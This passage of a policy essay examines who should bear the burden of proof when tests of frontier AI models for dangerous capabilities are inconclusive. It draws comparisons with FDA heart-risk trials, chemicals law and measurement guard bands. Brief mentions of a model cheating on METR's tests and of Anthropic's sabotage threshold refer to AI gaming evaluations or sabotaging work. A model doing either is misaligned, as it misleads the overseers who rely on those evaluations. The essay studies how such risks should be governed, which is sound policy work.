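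These reasons show how the consequences of doubt had changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. For ASL-3, this meant adding safeguards the company already had, but for later levels it could have meant stopping until the company had safeguards that might not exist. Anthropic considered defining the later levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It decided instead to stop making unilateral promises for those levels.

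The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also dropped the duty to assume that a model meets the threshold for automated AI research when Anthropic can't tell whether it does. Anthropic now says it will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that its models can replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Both are much higher bars than replacing one entry-level researcher.

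The sabotage threshold still covers less capable models, and Anthropic still has to explain its reasoning in Risk Reports, but an inconclusive result no longer has an automatic consequence.

### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the model had crossed the lower threshold, for known weapons, and added protections against both kinds of weapons.

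Both findings can be true, because the threshold for novel weapons requires much more than significant uplift. Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines this threshold as the ability to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A well-funded team would have to be able to use the model for every step from designing a weapon to deploying it, and the weapon would have to be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

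The 2025 policy had set a lower threshold at this level. A model would have crossed it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme, for example by greatly speeding up its existing work. Such programmes are a different group from "well-resourced threat actors", so Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold either. But Anthropic would have had to show that it hadn't, which would have been difficult after finding significant uplift.

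Anthropic revised this threshold only two weeks before it published the system card, saying it wanted the threshold to more closely match the danger it was concerned about. The change may have been an improvement, but a company that has probably already seen some of a model's results shouldn't be the only one to decide where the threshold belongs.

### Decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also treated doubt as a reason for safeguards. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI had launched under that classification, according to its system card.

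Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical". Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also paused some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

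On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Although the uncertain result led to a pause, OpenAI went ahead with a release after a clear finding of danger. That decision depended on its safeguards, so anyone assessing it has to examine how well they work.

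Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the company's internal councils review it. However, the councils may decide that the model doesn't need more safeguards, so reaching the alert threshold doesn't determine whether the company adds them when the councils remain unsure.

### When doubt led to safeguards

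| Model | What was in doubt | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help for novices with weapons | Added ASL-3 safeguards and released it |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | The same | Released it without ASL-3 safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High cyber capability | Treated it as High and released it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Judged it below the threshold and published a sabotage report |
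| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Novel weapons | Judged it below the threshold but added protections |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Critical cyber capability | Paused some work, then released it with restrictions |

Anthropic treated inconclusive results as a reason to apply stricter safeguards when those safeguards were ready and affordable. It changed its policy when a strict reading might have required safeguards it couldn't provide. This suggests that developers may weaken a voluntary burden of proof when meeting it becomes expensive, although Anthropic's stated concern about less careful competitors could also explain the change.

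OpenAI's pause is the strongest evidence on the other side. It delayed work on the company's most valuable new model before anyone had shown the model was Critical. But the delay lasted weeks, and it's unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted one of several months.

Six decisions by two companies are a small sample, and both companies chose what to publish. The record contains no evidence that Sonnet 4, Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5 was above the disputed threshold, so Anthropic may have been right each time. But a mistaken decision to clear a model can go unnoticed for a long time, and outsiders can't confirm these decisions without better evidence than Anthropic had.

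### Intermediate warning levels

A 2026 proposal, prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, would give partial evidence more weight. Developers would keep their existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, each with safeguards chosen in advance.

The proposal starts from an imbalance in how much evidence each conclusion requires. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons takes evidence about every stage of making and using one, and testing the whole process would be unethical. The developer can argue that the model hasn't crossed the threshold just by pointing to one stage where the evidence is missing or weak. A model that removes four of five obstacles can therefore get the same verdict as one that removes none.

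Warning levels would depend on things a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. They would focus on the obstacles that stop most attackers. If a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to add the agreed safeguards or justify not doing so.

A lower trigger can help even if somebody still has to prove that the model reached it. Suppose the red line is a 20% success rate, the warning level is 5%, and the test has 20 attempts. Under a proof-of-danger rule at 95% confidence, a model needs 8 successes to cross the red line but only 4 to trigger the warning:

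| True success rate | Chance of crossing the red line | Chance of triggering the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 13% |
| 30% | 23% | 89% |

The red line alone would miss most models with a true rate of 30%, while the warning level would catch most of them. The warning level would also restrict some models below the red line, so its safeguards should be less burdensome.

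Anthropic's virology tests for Opus 4 had a middle zone between 50% and 80%, but a score in that zone led only to more evaluation. If Anthropic had attached safeguards to the zone in advance, Sonnet 4 would have needed them too. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

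It is hard to choose warning levels that stay useful. The virology questions with images would have been a poor choice, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on them. A developer therefore has to be able to replace tests that have become too easy, but that power also lets it remove a warning it doesn't like. Anthropic's 2023 tests were also meant to be early warnings, and Anthropic could replace any test it found too cautious. The proposal leaves the levels to experts, but a developer could still move one after seeing that its new model had reached it, unless someone outside the company also has to approve changes.

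## Which mistake costs more, and what other regulators learned

Whoever sets a threshold or a warning level has to weigh two mistakes. Clearing a dangerous model may put it in an attacker's hands, while needlessly restricting a useful one keeps it from doctors, programmers and the people who defend computer networks. If one mistake would do far more harm than the other, it makes sense to demand more evidence before risking it.

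### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

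Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that scientists don't have to accept a hypothesis. They can report its probability and leave the decision to somebody else. In AI testing, the testers would estimate the chance of danger and an official would decide whether to release the model.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) why this division of labour is hard to maintain. Scientists make judgements long before they calculate a probability. In one example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it harmless risks missing a danger. METR faced a similar choice about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It published an estimate for each scoring rule, so readers could see how much the result depended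 on that choice.

### The error-cost rule

The argument becomes a formula once the costs have numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *R* the cost of a needless restriction and *W* the cost of a wrong clearance. Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is *p* × *W*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

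*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *W*)

If a wrong clearance is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold for restriction is a 1% probability of danger. The threshold is 10% if a wrong clearance is nine times as bad, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The formula doesn't support demanding 95% confidence for every danger. A 5% cut-off would be right if a wrong clearance were 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, but the ratio for a biological weapon is surely different from the ratio for a phishing email. To get *p*, the official also has to combine the test result with a view of how likely danger was before the test, which a 95% confidence bound doesn't do.

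Suppose a needless restriction costs $100 million and a wrong clearance $9.9 billion, so that restriction begins at 1%. A dangerous model passes the test 5% of the time, and a safe one 80% of the time. A pass then divides the odds of danger by 16, and a failure multiplies them by 4.75:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a pass | After a failure | Best decision | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
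| 50% | 5.9% | 83% | Restrict either way | $0 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 35% | Release only after a pass | $22.5 million |
| 1% | 0.06% | 4.6% | Release only after a pass | $74 million |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.5% | Release either way | $0 |

The same 5% error rate is too lax for the first model and unnecessary for the last. To clear the first model, the official would need a stricter test. If only 0.5% of dangerous models and still 80% of safe ones passed it, a pass would reduce the probability of danger from 50% to 0.6%.

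### When another test is worth the delay

The last column shows how much the test reduces the expected cost of a mistake. Without a test, the official would restrict the 10% model, at an expected cost of $90 million. With the test, the expected cost is $67.5 million, of which $49.5 million comes from dangerous models that pass and $18 million from safe ones that fail. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $22.5 million, including the cost of any delay.

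A test that can't change the decision is useless to the official, however precise it is. Tests are most useful when the evidence is close to the cut-off, which is also where developers have found their own thresholds hardest to apply. Waiting for results does little harm if the model would otherwise stay restricted, but if it would otherwise go on sale, users lose its benefits in the meantime.

A slow test also leaves less time to use the result. If a model will be replaced after six months, a three-month trial uses up half of its time on the market, even if it passes. METR's usual one or two weeks of testing would use up less than a tenth.

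### Disputed costs and probabilities

The rule can settle a release decision only among people who agree on the numbers. A company and a critic could agree on every test result, and agree that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, but still disagree about releasing it. If the company thinks releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the critic thinks it is 999 times as bad, the company will release the model and the critic would not.

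Setting the ratio is partly a moral question. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs in setting acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. They note that risk limits draw mostly on the principle of utility, which compares total harm with total benefit. Other principles give different criteria, such as whether the people at risk have consented. The error-cost rule gives a dollar lost by a bystander the same weight as a dollar earned by the company.

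The probabilities are just as open to dispute. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks. An analyst links variables, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are and how many of them filters stop, gives each a probability that depends on the others, and updates the result as evidence comes in. A critic can then identify which number to challenge. But the network can't supply a number for something nobody has observed, so in the worst cases the critic and the company may both still be relying on guesses.

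If someone treats the harm from a wrong clearance as almost unlimited, the cut-off falls to almost zero and no test can clear any model. Restricting a model can also lead to deaths, for example if it delays a medicine or leaves a hospital's network undefended, so a serious estimate has to include those losses.

### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof matters partly because one side controls much of the evidence, and the burden affects how much of it anyone else will see. If everyone had the same evidence and agreed on how bad each kind of mistake would be, the burden would hardly matter, because somebody would calculate the probability and compare it with the cut-off.

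The developer knows how it trained the model, what the logs contain and which tests went badly. If it has to prove the model is safe, it gains nothing by hiding a good result, so officials can reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. Requiring the government to prove danger instead would let the developer benefit from a lack of close scrutiny. But the government knows more about attackers and is better placed to supply that part of the evidence, since a developer can't fairly be expected to rebut a secret threat assessment.

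The developer can also test most cheaply. It has the hardware, the model without safeguards, and engineers who know how to get the best performance from it, months before outsiders have access. This advantage disappears for tests that need classified information or a high-security laboratory, and it is smaller for a new company than for one with a permanent testing team.

The developer profits from a release, while strangers bear much of any harm. Making the developer pay for the evidence shifts some of that burden back to the party that chose to take the risk. But users also benefit from releases, and a rule that keeps a harmless model off the market hurts them without giving them a say. Regulators may not speak up for them, because the public blames an agency for a disaster it allowed but rarely notices a benefit that never arrived. An agency with the power to refuse releases may therefore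 refuse too often.

A developer that must prove its model is safe has the strongest motive to report good results, so trust is the weakest reason for giving it the burden of proof. A government may not be neutral either, especially if it wants to use the model itself or is competing with another country. The remedy is a test that the developer pays for but somebody else scores, with an inconclusive result counting against the developer. Drug regulators have decades of experience with this arrangement.

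### The FDA's limit on heart risk

American law requires drug manufacturers to show that their drugs are safe. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further for type 2 diabetes drugs and set a numerical standard for how sure it wanted to be about one danger. This is a close precedent for a confidence bound on an AI model.

Until 2008, the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly because they lowered blood sugar, a stand-in for patients' long-term health. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) describes how a pooled analysis of small trials in 2007 linked one such drug, rosiglitazone, to 43% more heart attacks. The controversy led to a congressional investigation, and in July 2008 the FDA's advisers voted 14–2 to recommend a long-term heart safety trial or equivalent evidence for every new type 2 diabetes drug.

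The guidance that followed, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), is based on the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The consequences depend on the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval:

| Upper end of the interval | What the company should do |
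|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Collect more data before applying for approval, if necessary in a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Generally run a further trial after approval, to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further heart trial |

In the last two cases, the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks. Because the interval is two-sided, the rule is equivalent to a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence.

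The FDA also warned that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound were below 1.8. An interval centred on 1.5 that ended just below 1.8 would start at about 1.25, so the trial would have met the limit while showing that the drug raised the risk. An AI regulator that limits uplift needs the same caution, because a large enough study can show that a model helps attackers and still keep the upper bound under the limit.

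To limit bias, the guidance also recommended that an independent committee decide which events counted, without knowing which patients had received the drug, and that companies write down their statistical methods in advance. Trials were to include older and sicker patients, because healthy volunteers have too few heart attacks to reveal a problem. These were only recommendations, but according to Regier and colleagues, every new kind of diabetes drug approved after 2008 went through a dedicated heart trial.

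### What the heart trials cost

The limit largely determines the size of the trial. Suppose a drug has no effect on heart risk, half of the patients receive it, and the company wants a 90% chance of passing. By the standard formula, the number of patients who must have a heart attack, stroke or similar event is

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *L*)²

where *L* is the limit on the risk ratio. A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events and a limit of 1.3 about 611. The trial of semaglutide before its approval, with 3,297 patients, was indeed planned to continue until at least 122 events had occurred, as the FDA (2018) explains in a review of the rule. A company that had to meet the tighter limit before selling anything would need five times as many events.

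The original applications for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin contained only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events, while the later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. If two equal groups have the same risk, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 1.9 with 40 events and about 1.12 with 1,222.

This precision was expensive. In December 2008, the trade publication Pink Sheet (2008) reported an estimate that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, or $120 million to $180 million in total. Many trials were larger. Regier and colleagues give a typical range of 5,000 to 15,000 patients, and *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* mentions a trial of more than 14,000 diabetic patients at 660 sites that cost nearly $250 million. According to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*, by 2017 companies had enrolled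 more than 160,000 people in such trials since the rule began.

Regier and colleagues report that Bristol-Myers Squibb left the diabetes field and that other companies cut their investment because of the high cost of trials. The two-stage design also let a company win approval with interim results while its trial continued, which created a new problem. Sanofi withdrew an application in 2013 because it feared that disclosing interim data would damage the rest of its trial.

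### What the trials found

None of the first eight completed trials found the danger that had prompted the rule. By then the FDA had also cleared rosiglitazone, the drug that started the controversy.

The trials did find effects that nobody had required the companies to look for. Empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and liraglutide reduced major events by 13%. But more patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and there were more amputations among patients on canagliflozin. A company confident in its drug might have run some of these trials anyway, but it had much less reason to look for the harms.

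Regier and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who disagreed about whether the trials had been worth it. Silvio Inzucchi of Yale called trials of drugs that had shown no warning signs "an enormous waste of time, money, and effort". He softened his view after the results of the empagliflozin trial, which he had helped to lead. Most of the experts had ties to drug companies, as did the interviewers' employer, so the experts' opinions are weaker evidence than the trial results.

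In October 2018, an FDA panel voted 10–9 to keep requiring heart trials for all new type 2 diabetes drugs, though most members wanted changes, according to Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). The agency withdrew the rule in March 2020. Its replacement draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no fixed limit on the risk ratio. The FDA instead asks for a minimum amount of experience with the drug, including at least 1,500 patients treated for a year, 500 treated for two years and 600 with established cardiovascular disease. If a drug shows a worrying sign, the agency can still ask the company to rule out a meaningful degree of risk.

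The error-cost rule helps explain the change. Each clean trial lowered the probability that the next drug would be dangerous, and so reduced the value of another trial. Even so, if the eight drugs were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, eight clean results would leave a 95% upper bound of 31% on the share that raise heart risk. The FDA had to decide that this was good enough, given what the trials cost. An AI regulator could plan such a review from the start, and might have to tighten the rule as well as relax it, because each new model is usually more capable than the last.

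### Chemicals before and after 2016

American chemicals law began with the opposite default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that one posed an unreasonable risk. To order a company to test a chemical, the EPA generally first had to show that it might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA but didn't have to run safety tests first, and it could start production if the agency hadn't acted within 90 days.

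In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The court found that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined the options in between. It also objected that, for three groups of products, the ban would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

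The EPA lost even though nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, because it also had to show that no less burdensome rule would be adequate and that the benefits justified the cost. It banned no other existing chemical under that part of the law before Congress rewrote it in 2016. The new version dropped the least-burdensome test, made it easier for the agency to order studies, and required it to reach a finding on each new chemical before sale. In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the United States still imported.

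The ruling matters for any AI law that puts the burden of proof on the government. If officials must also prove that every weaker safeguard would fail, their burden is much heavier than the phrase "imminent risk" suggests.

The European Union took a different approach in REACH, its 2006 chemicals regulation. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, and larger quantities require more data.

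The slogan makes the rule sound stricter than it is. Almost every company has to submit data, but it doesn't normally have to prove that its substance is safe. Registration isn't approval, and European authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a substance. The burden of persuasion falls on the company only for certain substances of very high concern. It must then get permission for each use by showing that it controls the risks or that the benefits outweigh them.

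An AI version of this rule would keep a model off the market until its developer had completed the required evaluations. An inconclusive result would block the model only if it belonged to an especially dangerous class. This would deal with developers who test too little, but it would also need inspectors, because a company can submit poor data. European regulators found so many gaps in registrations that they raised the share they must check from 5% to 20%.

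### Guard bands in measurement

Engineers face the same problem whenever they measure a part that must stay within a limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the international organisations responsible for measurement standards, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must not cross, from the acceptance limit, which the measured value must not cross. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

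Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 100 units and the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 2 units. A common choice is a guard band of twice that uncertainty, so the inspector accepts the vessel only if the gauge reads 96 or lower. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector knew little about the pressure beforehand, a reading of 96 leaves a 2.3% chance that the true pressure is above 100. If wrongly accepting a vessel is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the error-cost rule sets the limit slightly lower, at about 95.3.

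The guard band can also lie outside the tolerance. The guide gives the example of speeding fines, where the police should be sure that a driver broke the limit. If the radar's standard uncertainty is 2%, an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure will fine drivers in a 100 km/h zone only if the radar reads above about 107 km/h. The officer is applying a proof-of-danger rule, while the pressure inspector is applying a proof-of-safety rule. JCGM 106 also covers "simple acceptance", which leaves measurement uncertainty out of the decision and corresponds to the point-estimate rule.

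A confidence bound on a capability test works like a guard band that shrinks as the test improves. With a 20% limit and 100 attempts, a model must score 13% or lower to pass, so the guard band is 7 points wide. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 2 points wide.

Metrologists include errors that repetition doesn't remove, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, and they can check the instrument against a reference standard. The comparison with AI testing is limited because AI testers have few such standards. A guard band calculated only from the number of attempts would be too narrow because it would leave out the errors that repetition doesn't remove.

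### An FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly. They give four main reasons: the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread beyond the user, and many different parties develop, adapt and deploy a model.

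The first problem is that frontier models are general-purpose. A diabetes drug has a stated use and a dose. Some AI products are similarly specific, and *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024. But a frontier model can write a poem or attack a network, and a customer can change what it does by adding tools. A regulator can still set a separate limit for each named danger, as the FDA did for heart risk, but this approach can miss other dangers. Doctors in the diabetes trials noticed heart failure and amputations because they followed patients' overall health for years, whereas a test of hacking tasks records little besides hacking.

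Adversaries further weaken the comparison with medical trials, because attackers deliberately look for ways around a safeguard and their methods change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work itself. A test designed around the first case would have missed much of the second. An approval for AI would therefore need an expiry date, or a requirement to retest when attackers learn something new.

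Models also change faster than drugs. The median follow-up in the saxagliptin trial was 2.1 years, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4. If a regulator used the FDA's two stages, with a loose limit before release and a tight one afterwards, many models would be obsolete before the second stage ended. The loose first stage is also riskier for a model with public parameters, because the model can't be withdrawn after release.

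Drug regulators have considered a partial solution. In 2018, the FDA asked its panel when results for one drug should count for others in the same class. An AI developer could similarly run a long trial on one model and compare later ones with it. Evidence of danger would carry over well, because a successor that is at least as capable will probably be as dangerous. A clean result for the old model would be much weaker evidence about a stronger one. Regier and colleagues also warn that a rule requiring trials only for the first drug in a class would penalise the company that developed it.

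The largest difference is in the number of observed harms. Heart attacks are common enough for a trial to count hundreds of them, but AI catastrophes are so rare that regulators have to use capability as a stand-in. The diabetes rule exists because people had lost faith in blood sugar as a stand-in. They feared that a drug could lower it and still damage the heart. The FDA could respond by counting heart attacks directly. An AI regulator can't do the same with biological attacks, and waiting until there were enough to count would defeat the purpose of the rule.

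The error-cost rule is also harder to apply under deep uncertainty, because it needs a probability of danger that reasonable people can defend. AI regulators have reason to be more cautious than the FDA because AI risks spread to outsiders. A patient who takes a drug accepts a risk in exchange for a benefit, while the victim of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods. *Certified Safe* is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime, but it also recommends better evaluations first. The FDA's history supports that order. In 1938, Congress first required drug makers to show safety before sale. The agency wrote its numerical limit on heart risk 70 years later, when it could draw on long experience with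 large randomised trials.
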